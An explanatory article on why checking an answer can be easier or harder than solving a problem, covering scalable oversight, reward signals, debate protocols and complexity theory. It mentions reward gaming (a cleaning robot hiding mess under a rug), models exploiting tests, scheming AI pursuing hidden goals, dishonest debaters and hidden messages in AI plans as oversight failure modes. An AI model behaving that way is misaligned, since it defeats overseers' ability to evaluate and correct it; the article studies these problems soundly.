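# Difficulty of Solving a Problem versus Difficulty of Checking Its Answer

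## What overseers do, and the two meanings of a hard problem

How hard a problem is to solve often differs from how hard a proposed answer is to check. A crossword may take an evening to fill in and a few minutes to check against its clues, while a language model can summarise a thousand-page history in seconds and leave its reader with days of work to find out whether the summary is right. The distinction matters in the study of artificial intelligence because developers rely on judgments of AI systems' answers to train the systems and to decide how far to trust them, so unreliable judgments make the training unreliable.

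### The signals an overseer supplies

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) notes that the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions. Developers then adjust the model with feedback on particular answers. The overseer is the person, group of people or weaker model that supplies this feedback.

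The feedback takes four common forms. If the question is how many prime numbers lie between 100 and 200, the overseer can write the correct answer, 21, and the developers adjust the model to make that answer more probable. The overseer can instead grade the model's own answer. In the third form, the model offers two answers, say 21 and 23, and the overseer picks the better one. Developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences, so that they can score far more answers than people could read. Finally, a program can compare the model's number with a stored key or, if the task was to write software, run the software against a set of tests. A training signal that a program computes in this way is called a verifiable reward.

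Reinforcement learning uses grades, preferences and automatic checks to make a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well and less likely to repeat behaviour that scored badly. When the scores come from people, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues call it very effective when human evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad, and they study what happens when evaluators can't.

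An overseer who writes the answer has to solve the problem. An overseer who grades or compares answers only has to judge them, which may be much less work, though for the primes it isn't, because the only way to choose between 21 and 23 is to count. An automatic check still relies on somebody having counted the primes once and stored the result. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, describes this as front-loading. With an answer key, checking any number of attempts at a competition maths problem is trivial, but if the key is wrong, every check is wrong in the same way.

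Developers use the same signals to evaluate a model after training it. An overseer who lets a certain kind of wrong answer through during training will probably let it through during evaluation as well, so the model's score won't reflect those errors.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists scalable oversight as one of five practical research problems about accidents with AI. The problem is how to get the right behaviour when the true objective takes too much effort to evaluate often. In the paper's running example, a robot cleans an office, and its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. That would take too long for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible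 on the floor. A robot can do well on visible dirt by sweeping the mess under the rug.

Later authors worded the problem differently. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, credit the 2016 paper with the question of how to give a model a good reward signal when it is hard to assess whether its outputs are correct. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents the original alongside a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

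These two problems differ. The user in the office could always lift the rug, and a bigger budget would pay for more checks. An overseer who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, however long they look, has a worse problem that money alone won't fix. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the value of a position in a game as an example of something people find hard to evaluate.

Some proposals aim to strengthen the overseer by having models criticise each other's answers while a person referees, or help split a big question into smaller ones that a person can judge. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

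Another response is to leave the overseer as limited as before and rely on the model to generalise. Hase and colleagues study easy-to-hard generalization, meaning how well a model does on hard problems after training only on easy ones. They do so because hard problems are expensive to label and the labels are often wrong. They point out that people with doctorates and doctoral students can err as much as 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics questions. If good labels on school-level questions were enough to bring out a model's existing ability to answer university-level ones, nobody would need to label the university-level ones.

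Burns and colleagues test a related idea, weak-to-strong generalization. They train a strong model on the faulty labels of a much weaker one and check whether the strong model ends up better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, such as one that writes a million lines of complicated code. The hope is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the supervisor only needs to elicit it. In the easy-to-hard case the labels are reliable but don't cover the hard problems, while in the weak-to-strong case they cover hard problems too but some are wrong.

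### Two ways for a problem to be hard

Both hopes are about hard problems, and "hard" can mean hard to solve or hard to check. A problem can be one, the other, both or neither, and all four cases occur in ordinary life.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | A short sum | A confident summary of a long book that the reader has not read |
| **Hard to do** | A crossword | An argument that a new AI system is safe |

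A short sum is easy to check because the checker can redo it. Wei observes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, so longer sums are harder both to solve and to check.

In a crossword, by contrast, the solver tries word after word against the clues and the crossing letters. The checker only has to see whether the finished grid fits them, however many wrong words the solver tried first.

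The book summary is easier to write than to check. A language model given the text can write one in seconds, and somebody who doesn't care about accuracy can write one without the text. The reader can judge the prose and perhaps look up a few dates, but can't tell from the summary alone whether an episode was invented or a chapter left out. To be sure, the reader would have to read the book, and by then could have written the summary. Wei lists other such cases. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and proposing a new diet takes one sentence, while finding out whether it does a general population any good takes years.

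A historian who knows the book well would spot the invented episode at once. A task's position in the table depends on who solves it, who checks it, and how much time each has.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, discusses the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers cannot put a dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real case.

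Overseers also have to combine the evidence, which is easy to get badly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each support the claim that the system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten papers are mistaken is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten instead rest on a single shared assumption that has a one-in-five chance of being false, the chance that they all fail together is one in five. A reviewer could read every paper, find no fault in any of them, and still not know which calculation applies.

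Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of work a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it lacks clear criteria and that human judgment about it is systematically wrong. They accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models tend to state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive, and they worry mainly about stronger systems. How firmly a safety argument belongs in the bottom right corner therefore depends on the system.

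*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, has a similar table that sorts tasks by how novel they are and how far a program can check the result. Frontier research and product strategy fall in the worst quadrant, where tasks are novel and hard for a program to check. Standard reports are routine but still need a human reviewer, like the book summary.

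### Why the difference matters for training

Suppose that a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts and that a reliable automatic check exists. If the developers let it try 300 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The check can identify a successful attempt even if nobody knew the solution method in advance. Training then makes similar attempts more likely, so the next round starts from a higher success rate. A low success rate therefore mostly increases the number of attempts needed for training, unless it is so low that no practical number of attempts would produce a success.

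Wei turns this observation into what he calls verifier's law, which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The second claim is hard to refute because a defender can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. The first claim has a clear mechanism. When checks run in seconds and in parallel, and closely track the quality of the answer, a model can go through many training steps and get useful information from each.

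The AI systems of 2026 are very good at tasks that are hard to do and easy to check. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of that conjecture about prime numbers, open since 1859, after about six weeks of work with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. According to the report, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof a day later, although Alpöge does not yet understand all of it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, will not consider an award until the proof has been published and at least two more years have passed.

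Results like this, and most published scores, give little information about the tasks in the right-hand column of the table. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI systems, asks for tasks that are hard to solve and that a program can mark almost without error. It advises rejecting anything with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". This is sensible advice for getting trustworthy scores, but it limits benchmarks to tasks that, like crosswords, are hard to solve and easy to check. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, this restriction is why benchmark scores have risen quickly and why they tend to overstate what the systems can do.

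In the same training for book summaries, the model writes many summaries and an overseer who has not read the book marks them. The overseer tends to favour summaries that sound confident and coherent, and a false summary can be both. Training then rewards those qualities even when the summary is wrong, and more examples reinforce the problem, even though summarising is easy. Training could still work if the overseer's mistakes were random. An overseer who gave the wrong verdict 20% of the time, regardless of the answer, would pass 80% of good summaries and 20% of bad ones, so over enough examples training would favour the good ones. Bowkis and colleagues therefore hold that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because human approval does not indicate correctness on those tasks.

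They think developers can get around it either by improving the signal with some method of scalable oversight, or by training on related tasks that are easier to supervise and trusting the model to generalise. But nobody can directly measure whether the model generalised, because that would mean evaluating its answers to the task that people cannot evaluate.

Experimenters get around this by choosing hard problems whose answers they already have. Hase and colleagues sort questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps, and score the model against stored answers. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses competition mathematics, with levels 1 to 3 as the easy problems and levels 4 and 5 as the hard ones. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they use correct labels for scientific purposes, and that such labels will not exist for tasks that superhuman models solve and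 people cannot evaluate. This choice is reasonable, since the experiments would have no result to report without known answers. But it means that the hard questions are mostly hard to answer and easy to check for anyone with the answer key. How far the results apply to the book summary or the safety argument depends on whether a model that generalises across the rows of the table also generalises across its columns.

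## Definitions: hard to solve, hard to label, hard to check

One simple measure of difficulty is the failure rate, or how often attempts at a task fail. This rate depends on who makes the attempt, how much time and which tools they have, and what counts as correct, so a difficulty figure is incomplete without those details.

### Solving difficulty

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) assigns each question q a set of correct answers, A(q). For "How many primes lie between 100 and 200?", the set contains only the number 21, in any notation. For "Name a prime between 100 and 200", it contains 21 different numbers.

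A solver s works on q with some budget of time and tools and produces an answer a. Then:

solving difficulty of q for s = probability that a is not in A(q)

If someone with a pencil and two minutes miscounts the primes in three attempts out of ten, the solving difficulty for that person is 0.3. If that person is the overseer who writes the answer a model will train on, 0.3 is also the labelling difficulty.

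Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, estimated such rates by sampling 64 answers per problem from each of 15 language models. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its answers that are right, and solving difficulty is one minus the pass rate. They ranked the problems by the average pass rate across all the models. That average measures difficulty for those 15 models, and other solvers might rank the problems differently. Burns and colleagues used chess puzzles with Elo ratings that reflect how human players fare against them, and they warn that puzzles easy for humans can be hard for models, and the reverse.

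Difficulty also depends on the solver's budget, including time. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes a test for telling AI agents from people, using tasks that agents handle readily but people can't finish within a tight time limit. Many of those people could presumably finish the tasks if they had an afternoon.

Another measure of difficulty is how much budget a task uses. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) counted the tool calls that the language model GLM-4.5 made on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long searches. The model made about 75 calls to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one. Such counts should be reported with a failure rate, because a checker may make few calls because it is careless.

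The same paper gives an example of why the standard of correctness matters. Writing code may be fairly easy, while showing that it has no security holes can take a full audit. If "right" means that the code runs, both writing and checking are easy. If it means that no attacker can exploit the code, both are much harder, even though the request to the programmer may be the same.

### Checking difficulty

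A checker c receives a question and a candidate answer, and accepts or rejects it. The candidates come from some source, such as a particular model, which gives a right answer with probability p. The checker can make two kinds of error:

false acceptance = probability that c accepts a, given that a is wrong

false rejection = probability that c rejects a, given that a is right

Checking difficulty is the overall rate of misjudgment, p × false rejection rate + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate, where p is the proportion of answers that are correct. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls these error rates the false negative rate and the false positive rate.

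The overall rate can make a useless checker look good, since someone who accepts every answer misjudges only 10% of them when the source is right 90% of the time. This matters for interpreting a result in *Hard2Verify* (2025), in which three models wrote solutions to open-ended maths problems and then marked each step of their own work. Human annotators marked the same steps. For all three models, the share of steps marked correctly was higher than the share written correctly. The two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step, because it would agree with the annotators only on the steps it had written correctly. The result therefore shows that the models did better than blanket approval, but not how many of the wrong steps they caught.

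A checker with a low false acceptance rate can still accept mostly wrong answers. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, ran the public tests of two programming benchmarks, TACO and CodeContests, on programs written by the model Qwen3-4B. A right program passes every test, so false rejection was zero. False acceptance was similar on the two benchmarks, about 12% on TACO and 9% on CodeContests, but 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong on TACO, against 20.7% on CodeContests. The difference comes mostly from how often the model's programs were right, which the figures imply was about 6% of the time on TACO and 25% on CodeContests.

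The source of the answers also affects the false acceptance rate itself. In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, one checker, the model Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong maths solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, while a strong model often made an early mistake and carried it through an otherwise coherent solution. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) makes the general point that some false claims clash with arithmetic or with the evidence they cite, while others take essentially the same expertise to catch as to answer the question correctly.

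### What "hard to label" means

Developers use "label" to mean either an answer or a judgment of one. In a question-answer dataset, the label is the answer, so an overseer has to solve the problem to label it. For example, labelling "What is the capital of Burkina Faso?" requires knowing that it is Ouagadougou. In preference data the label marks the better of two answers, and in reward data it is a score, so the overseer labels by checking answers that already exist.

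*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), a paper on training models to point out flaws in answers, notes that it is easier to criticise a poor story plot than to write a good story. A collection of stories could therefore be hard to label if labelling means writing a good story, but easy if it means criticising the stories already there.

Hase and colleagues present their work as a case of scalable oversight, yet they define hardness by "human ability to correctly label the data". The properties they list all concern reaching an answer: only specialists can solve the problem, or people take longer to solve it, feel less sure of their solution, disagree with equally expert colleagues, or know a reliable method that costs a lot. This definition suits their datasets, in which the label is the answer. But a difficult crossword has several of these properties and is still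 easy to check.

Supervision difficulty is the smaller of the labelling difficulty L and the checking difficulty C, both measured for the same overseer with the same budget. It is the smaller because an overseer who can either label or check can choose the easier one. If an overseer would write a wrong answer 60% of the time but misjudges only 10% of the model's answers, L is 0.6, C is 0.1, and the supervision difficulty is 0.1.

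Checking an answer can be harder than solving the problem. A programmer may be able to write a correct twenty-line function in ten minutes but be unable to vouch for a tangled two-thousand-line program meant to do the same job. Checking also gets harder as the model's mistakes become subtler, while labelling difficulty stays the same. Labelling difficulty therefore limits how hard checking can get, because an overseer can label the question from scratch instead. This limit helps little on questions that overseers nearly always get wrong.

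It helps to report L and C alongside the minimum, because the minimum alone hides some things. A wrong written answer and a wrong verdict can do different damage in training. And if the model never produces a right answer, an overseer with perfect judgment will reject everything, and the model will learn only what to avoid.

### Four tasks an overseer may be given

An overseer may have to write an answer, grade one, compare two, or grade one that comes with help. That help may be a certificate, which is material that makes the answer quick to check, or an assistant's critique of the answer.

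| Task | What the overseer receives | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Write the answer | The question | Look for divisors of each number from 101 to 199 and count the numbers that have none |
| Grade one answer | "23", with no working | The same count, then a glance at the answer |
| Compare two answers | "21" and "23", each with its list of primes | Test the two numbers that appear on only one list, 119 and 161 |
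| Grade with a critique | "23" with its list, and a note that 119 = 7 × 17 and 161 = 7 × 23 | Two multiplications, enough to reject the list |

Comparing takes little work here because the overseer can skip everything the answers have in common. But the overseer learns only that 21 is better supported than 23, not that 21 is correct, because both lists might have left out the same prime.

The critique helps because the answer is wrong. No equally short note could confirm that 21 is right. An assistant could give a factor for each of the 78 other numbers, proving that there are at most 21 primes, but the overseer would still have to test the remaining 21. *A Verifier Hierarchy* (2025) defines a solver as a verifier whose certificate has length zero, so solving a problem and checking an answer with help can be compared by certificate length.

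*Self-critiquing models* found that critiques written by a model helped people spot flaws in summaries, though they still missed more than half of them. Some paid labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot, and others looked for problems in them. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with up to eight critiques, and the critiques didn't make them take appreciably longer.

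Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested something close to comparison. Thirty-two graduates worked on 64 multiple-choice maths questions from Chinese high-school tests. Working alone, they were right 66.29% of the time. Participants who saw two other people's worked answers were right 82.50% of the time, and those who also saw two earlier assessments of those answers were right 90.62% of the time. The average time per person stayed at about 15 minutes.

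Some of this gain comes from pooling several people's work. A majority vote of five independent answers, which takes about as much total labour as the final stage, scored 81.81%, leaving roughly nine percentage points of the gain attributable to the assessments. Participants at every stage ended by choosing an answer, so the experiment measured how well people answer with help, not how often they would accept a wrong answer or reject a right one.

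### How far apart the two difficulties can be

Suppose that a question has exactly one right answer and that comparing two answers is cheap. A checker can then solve the question independently and see whether the answers match, so

cost of checking ≤ cost of solving + cost of comparing

If an overseer needs 20 minutes to solve a problem and 10 seconds to compare two numbers, checking an answer never has to take longer than 20 minutes and 10 seconds. It may take far less if there is a shortcut.

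Checking an answer by solving the problem and comparing results also limits the errors. Suppose the overseer solves the problem correctly 70% of the time. They reject a right answer whenever their own is wrong, which happens 30% of the time. They accept a wrong answer only if they made the same mistake, say 5% of the time. If half of the candidates are right, checking difficulty is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175, compared with a solving difficulty of 0.3. Neither error rate can exceed the solving difficulty, so their average can't either.

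Zhou and colleagues found that language models tend to check a candidate answer by producing their own reference answer and comparing the two. When models wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their reference answer contained a mistake 39.1% of the time, according to another model that reviewed the rejections.

Comparing a short mathematical answer with a known correct one takes little compute. Chandak and colleagues had language models grade answers to difficult competition problems and measured their agreement with a rule-based grader, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it was given the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 0.72 without it.

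A limit also runs in the other direction. If a question has only k possible answers, a solver can check them one by one, so

cost of solving ≤ k × cost of checking

If a question has four options and each takes three minutes to check, solving it takes at most 12 minutes. If exactly one option is right, solving it takes at most nine minutes, because rejecting three options shows that the fourth is right.

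However, errors add up quickly as the number of options grows. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 5% of incorrect options and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, and its errors are independent. It judges all four options correctly with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With ten options, that probability falls to about 60%. With a thousand, the checker wrongly accepts about 50 on average.

A solver that isn't given a list of options may be able to generate its own. *Self-critiquing models* notes that sampling repeatedly and filtering the samples with a good judge can close the gap between producing answers and recognising them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) adds that replacing the judge with a majority vote doesn't close the gap, because the model can't tell its right answers from plausible wrong ones.

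When a solver keeps sampling until a checker accepts an answer, the quality of the checker limits the solver's accuracy. Lu and colleagues show that this accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right. If the solver is right 1% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, that share is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%.

### Multiple-choice questions

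Both limits apply to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a question has four options and takes an overseer 12 minutes to solve by the quickest method available. Checking one option must take at least three minutes, since otherwise the overseer could solve the question faster by checking all four. It need not take more than about 12 minutes, since the overseer could solve the question and compare answers. The lower limit doesn't apply to a crossword, which is why checking a completed one can be so much faster than filling it in.

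Listing the options also changes the solver's task. A solver can find which of 2, 3, 5 and 7 satisfies x³ + x = 130 by trying each one, without knowing how to solve a cubic equation. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes models using this "plug-and-chug" tactic.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on the same 150 news questions with and without five listed options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them. Blind guessing on the questions the models couldn't answer would have raised accuracy only to about 77%. The other ten points probably came from ruling out unlikely options and recognising answers the models couldn't retrieve unaided.

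*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) also reports that answer options inflate scores on calculation questions. But its alternative format requires the model to write a working program, so some of the drop in scores may reflect weak coding.

Some multiple-choice tests have answer choices that give away the correct answer even without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on only the answer choices of MMLU-Pro, a widely used test with ten options per question, and it picked the correct one 41% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. A high score on such a test can therefore come from solving the problems, checking the options, or exploiting clues in the options.

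When a question has a short list of possible answers, an overseer without the answer key usually finds checking an answer about as hard as solving the question. Three of the four datasets that Hase and colleagues use have this format, with either listed options or a choice between yes and no, so the ambiguity in "hard to label" matters little on those datasets. It matters more when a question has no short list of answers.

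### Where the limits break down

Solving a problem and comparing answers can reject a correct answer when many answers are acceptable. Asked to name a prime between 100 and 200, an overseer may think of 101 while the model offers 137. The overseer has to test 137 directly, which is easy, but testing an essay or a business plan directly may be hard. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for any network of points and lines that contains a loop. Finding the loop in a proposed network is simple, while deciding whether the network has the same structure as a reference one can be much harder. They call this matching problem NP-hard, though no one has proved that it is. Matching could also reject a correct network because its structure differs from the reference.

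A correct answer can also be hard to recognize because it can be written in different forms. One student integrates sin x cos x and gets ½ sin² x, and another gets −¼ cos 2x. Both are correct because the two expressions differ only by a constant, but someone who compares them symbol by symbol will mark one of them wrong. Differentiating either answer gives sin x cos x, which confirms that both are correct.

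*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this kind of direct check when generating new integration problems. It verifies each problem together with its reference solution, so it can keep a valid problem even when every sampled solver fails. Such a problem has a measured solving difficulty of 1 for those solvers, although a program can check a correct answer.

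Both limits concern final answers, but a correct answer can come from faulty reasoning. Someone who strikes out the sixes in 16/64 gets the right answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the value is 1/3. An overseer who solves the problem and compares answers would pass the 1/4 and, if that verdict were used as a training signal, would reward the method. If the reasoning must also be correct, many derivations are acceptable, so the overseer has to read the one given. Zhou and colleagues count a response as correct whenever its final answer is correct, so in their data a checker that rejected the 16/64 response for its bogus cancellation would have made a false rejection.

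The definitions stop working when people disagree about what belongs in A(q). *Good Benchmarks* proposes a practical test in which two experts each write a program to check solutions to the same task description, and any solution that passes one program should pass the other. Two game designers checking whether a game had become more fun would probably fail this test. If researchers use a stand-in, such as the majority verdict of a panel of players, the failure rates are well defined again, but they measure how well somebody predicts the panel.

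The claim that an AI system isn't scheming is either true or false, whether or not anybody can tell. The difficulty of solving the problem and the difficulty of checking an answer are therefore both well defined, even if nobody has the cases with known answers needed to estimate them.

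## Whether checking is easier than solving in general

When a question has one right answer, an overseer can check a proposed answer by solving the problem and comparing the two, so checking never takes much more work than solving. Many proposals for supervising AI depend on the stronger hope that checking usually takes much less work. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems take, describes a large class of problems whose answers are quick to check. It also describes problems whose answers are easy to produce but hard to check.

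### Short certificates

To find out whether any whole number from 2 to 90 divides 8,633 exactly, someone can try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and will find one that does on the 24th division. Someone who is given the number 89 needs only one division, 8,633 ÷ 89 = 97, to check that the answer is "yes". The number 89 is called a certificate for that answer.

The gap between solving and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. With trial division, adding two digits to the number means about ten times as many candidates to try, but makes the certificate only one digit longer. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, multiplies two 1,000-digit primes. Better methods than trial division exist, but nobody knows one that would recover the two primes on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, and the security of the internet depends on that. Checking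 a proposed pair takes a single multiplication, which is about a million one-digit multiplications by the method taught in school and takes a computer a split second.

Computer scientists generalise this idea with the class NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if it has a checking procedure V that meets three conditions:

- When the right answer for an input x is yes, there is a certificate c, not much longer than x, that makes V accept.
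- When the right answer is no, no certificate makes V accept.
- The running time of V grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube.

The second condition means that V never accepts a wrong answer, whatever certificate it receives. It can still reject a right answer if it doesn't receive a good certificate.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most theorists believe that NP contains much more than P, but no one has proved it. If they are right, some problems can be checked quickly but not solved quickly.

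This conjecture, P ≠ NP, does not show that checking is easier than solving in general, though people often take it to. John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The conjecture therefore leaves open how many of the problems people care about have answers that are easy to check.

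The conjecture that P ≠ NP concerns the hardest inputs as inputs get longer, so it doesn't measure how hard a particular problem of a particular size is to solve. Proving it also wouldn't settle whether factoring is hard, since a fast way to factor numbers could still exist.

The length of a certificate limits how much time it can save. If a certificate is b bits long and checking with it takes time g, a solver without it can try all 2ᵇ possible certificates, so solving takes at most about 2ᵇ × g. If solving takes a million times longer than checking, the certificate must therefore have at least 20 bits, about as much information as a six-digit number. *A Verifier Hierarchy*, the 2025 paper that treats a solver as a verifier with an empty certificate, proves a bound of this form. Because the minimum length is so small, it seldom prevents checking from being much quicker than solving. The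 obstacle is more often that no one knows of a suitable certificate.

### Easy to produce, hard to recognise

Wentworth's own example compares writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, with verifying that a given program halts. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a word is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide whether every program halts. Running a program that halts will eventually show that it does, but a person who has waited a year can't tell whether the program needs another minute or will run forever.

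Solving the problem and comparing answers doesn't help an overseer here, because there are infinitely many right answers. An overseer who writes their own halting program is no closer to knowing whether the program they are checking halts.

Several commenters thought the example unfair because it compares writing one easy program with judging every possible program. A program with no loops is easy both to write and to approve. But an overseer doesn't always choose what to judge, and may have to review programs written with methods they don't understand well. As one commenter on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* put it, people control how they produce things but not how others do.

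A commenter on the halting post suggested semiprimes as a better example. A semiprime is the product of two primes, such as 8,633. Semiprimes are easy to produce, even from enormous primes, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. Recognising them is hard because nobody knows a general method that is much quicker than factoring the number. For example, 8,671 looks much like 8,633 but has three prime factors, 13 × 23 × 29.

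This difficulty disappears if the person who made the number hands over the two primes, because the checker can then multiply them and test that each is prime. How hard a semiprime is to check therefore depends on what information comes with it. Reading a coded message also depends on having extra information, since anyone can encode a message with a public key but only the holder of the private key can read it.

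### "Here is a flaw" and "there are no flaws"

Confirming that a program has a bug can be much easier than confirming that it has none, because a single failing input is a short certificate of the bug, while the absence of bugs is a claim about every input. Suppose that a program should return the larger of two 32-bit numbers. If it returns the smaller for some pair, anyone given that pair can confirm the bug by running the program once. Showing by testing that it has no bug would require running it on all 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

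Co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is "Does this program work on every input of this length?", because one failing input shows that the answer is no. Most theorists believe that some problems in co-NP have no short certificates for their "yes" answers, but this is also unproven.

Some claims that something doesn't exist have short certificates. For example, the factorisation 8,633 = 89 × 97, with both factors prime, certifies that no number from 2 to 80 divides 8,633, because a number breaks down into primes in only one way. A short proof based on the code could likewise replace the 585 years of tests for the program that returns the larger of two numbers. The first example relies on a theorem about whole numbers, and the second works because the program is simple and its purpose is precise. A reviewer looking for security holes in a large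 system usually has neither advantage.

A comment on Wentworth's halting post sorts questions about AI plans in the same way. Verifying that a plan contains no hidden message resembles a problem in co-NP, since seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that no message is there. Deciding whether a plan is the first stage of an attempt at world domination is closer to a harder class, PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Working out who can force a win in a board game is typical of PSPACE, because each move has to be good against every reply.

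### Judges who can ask questions

A checker who can ask questions, as in an interactive proof, can verify more than one who only reads a certificate. Suppose a prover claims that two balls differ in colour, and the checker is colour-blind. The checker hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they changed places. The prover always knows if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a checker with limited time can use interactive proofs to verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, including claims that no flaw exists. The checker must choose questions that the prover can't predict, and the prover may need far more computing power than any real system has.

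In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method in which two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. If one gives a false summary of a thousand-page book, the other can point to the chapter it misreports, then to the page, and the judge has to read only that page. They showed that if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited computation can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. This requires that the judge decide the last small question correctly, that the debaters oppose each other, and that the honest one can find the weak step. The last requirement can fail when a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into so many plausible steps that neither side can locate the bad one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol in which the honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their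 proof assumes that tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the main conclusion. An argument that a new AI system is safe might not meet that assumption, because it relies on many uncertain and connected pieces of evidence.

### Leike's argument

The best-known argument that people can supervise systems more capable than they are comes from Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever in 2023. According to an interview with Leike that year on the podcast AXRP (episode 24), the team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years by building a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human level and using it to solve the rest of the problem. The plan depends on people being able to tell whether the AI researcher's work is good.

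Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. The argument has three premises:

1. In most fields, judging a piece of work takes less skill than producing it.
2. Alignment research is one of those fields.
3. AI assistants widen the judge's advantage, by finding things that the judge can then confirm.

If all three are true, people can supervise AI systems that are better than them at alignment research. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) accordingly describes OpenAI's approach as combining better training on human feedback, evaluation by people with AI help, and automated alignment research.

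The first premise is about most fields, so single counterexamples such as halting programs can't refute it. Leike accepts exceptions such as encryption. The disagreement is about how common the exceptions are and whether alignment research is one.

### Are most fields easier to judge than to work in?

In everyday life, checking does seem easier than solving. Replying to the halting example, Christiano pointed out that it is easier to review a paper than to write one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort the fraudster put in, and that users can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. He thought the intuition came more from these experiences than from complexity theory, and that they mattered because they come up wherever people want to delegate work.

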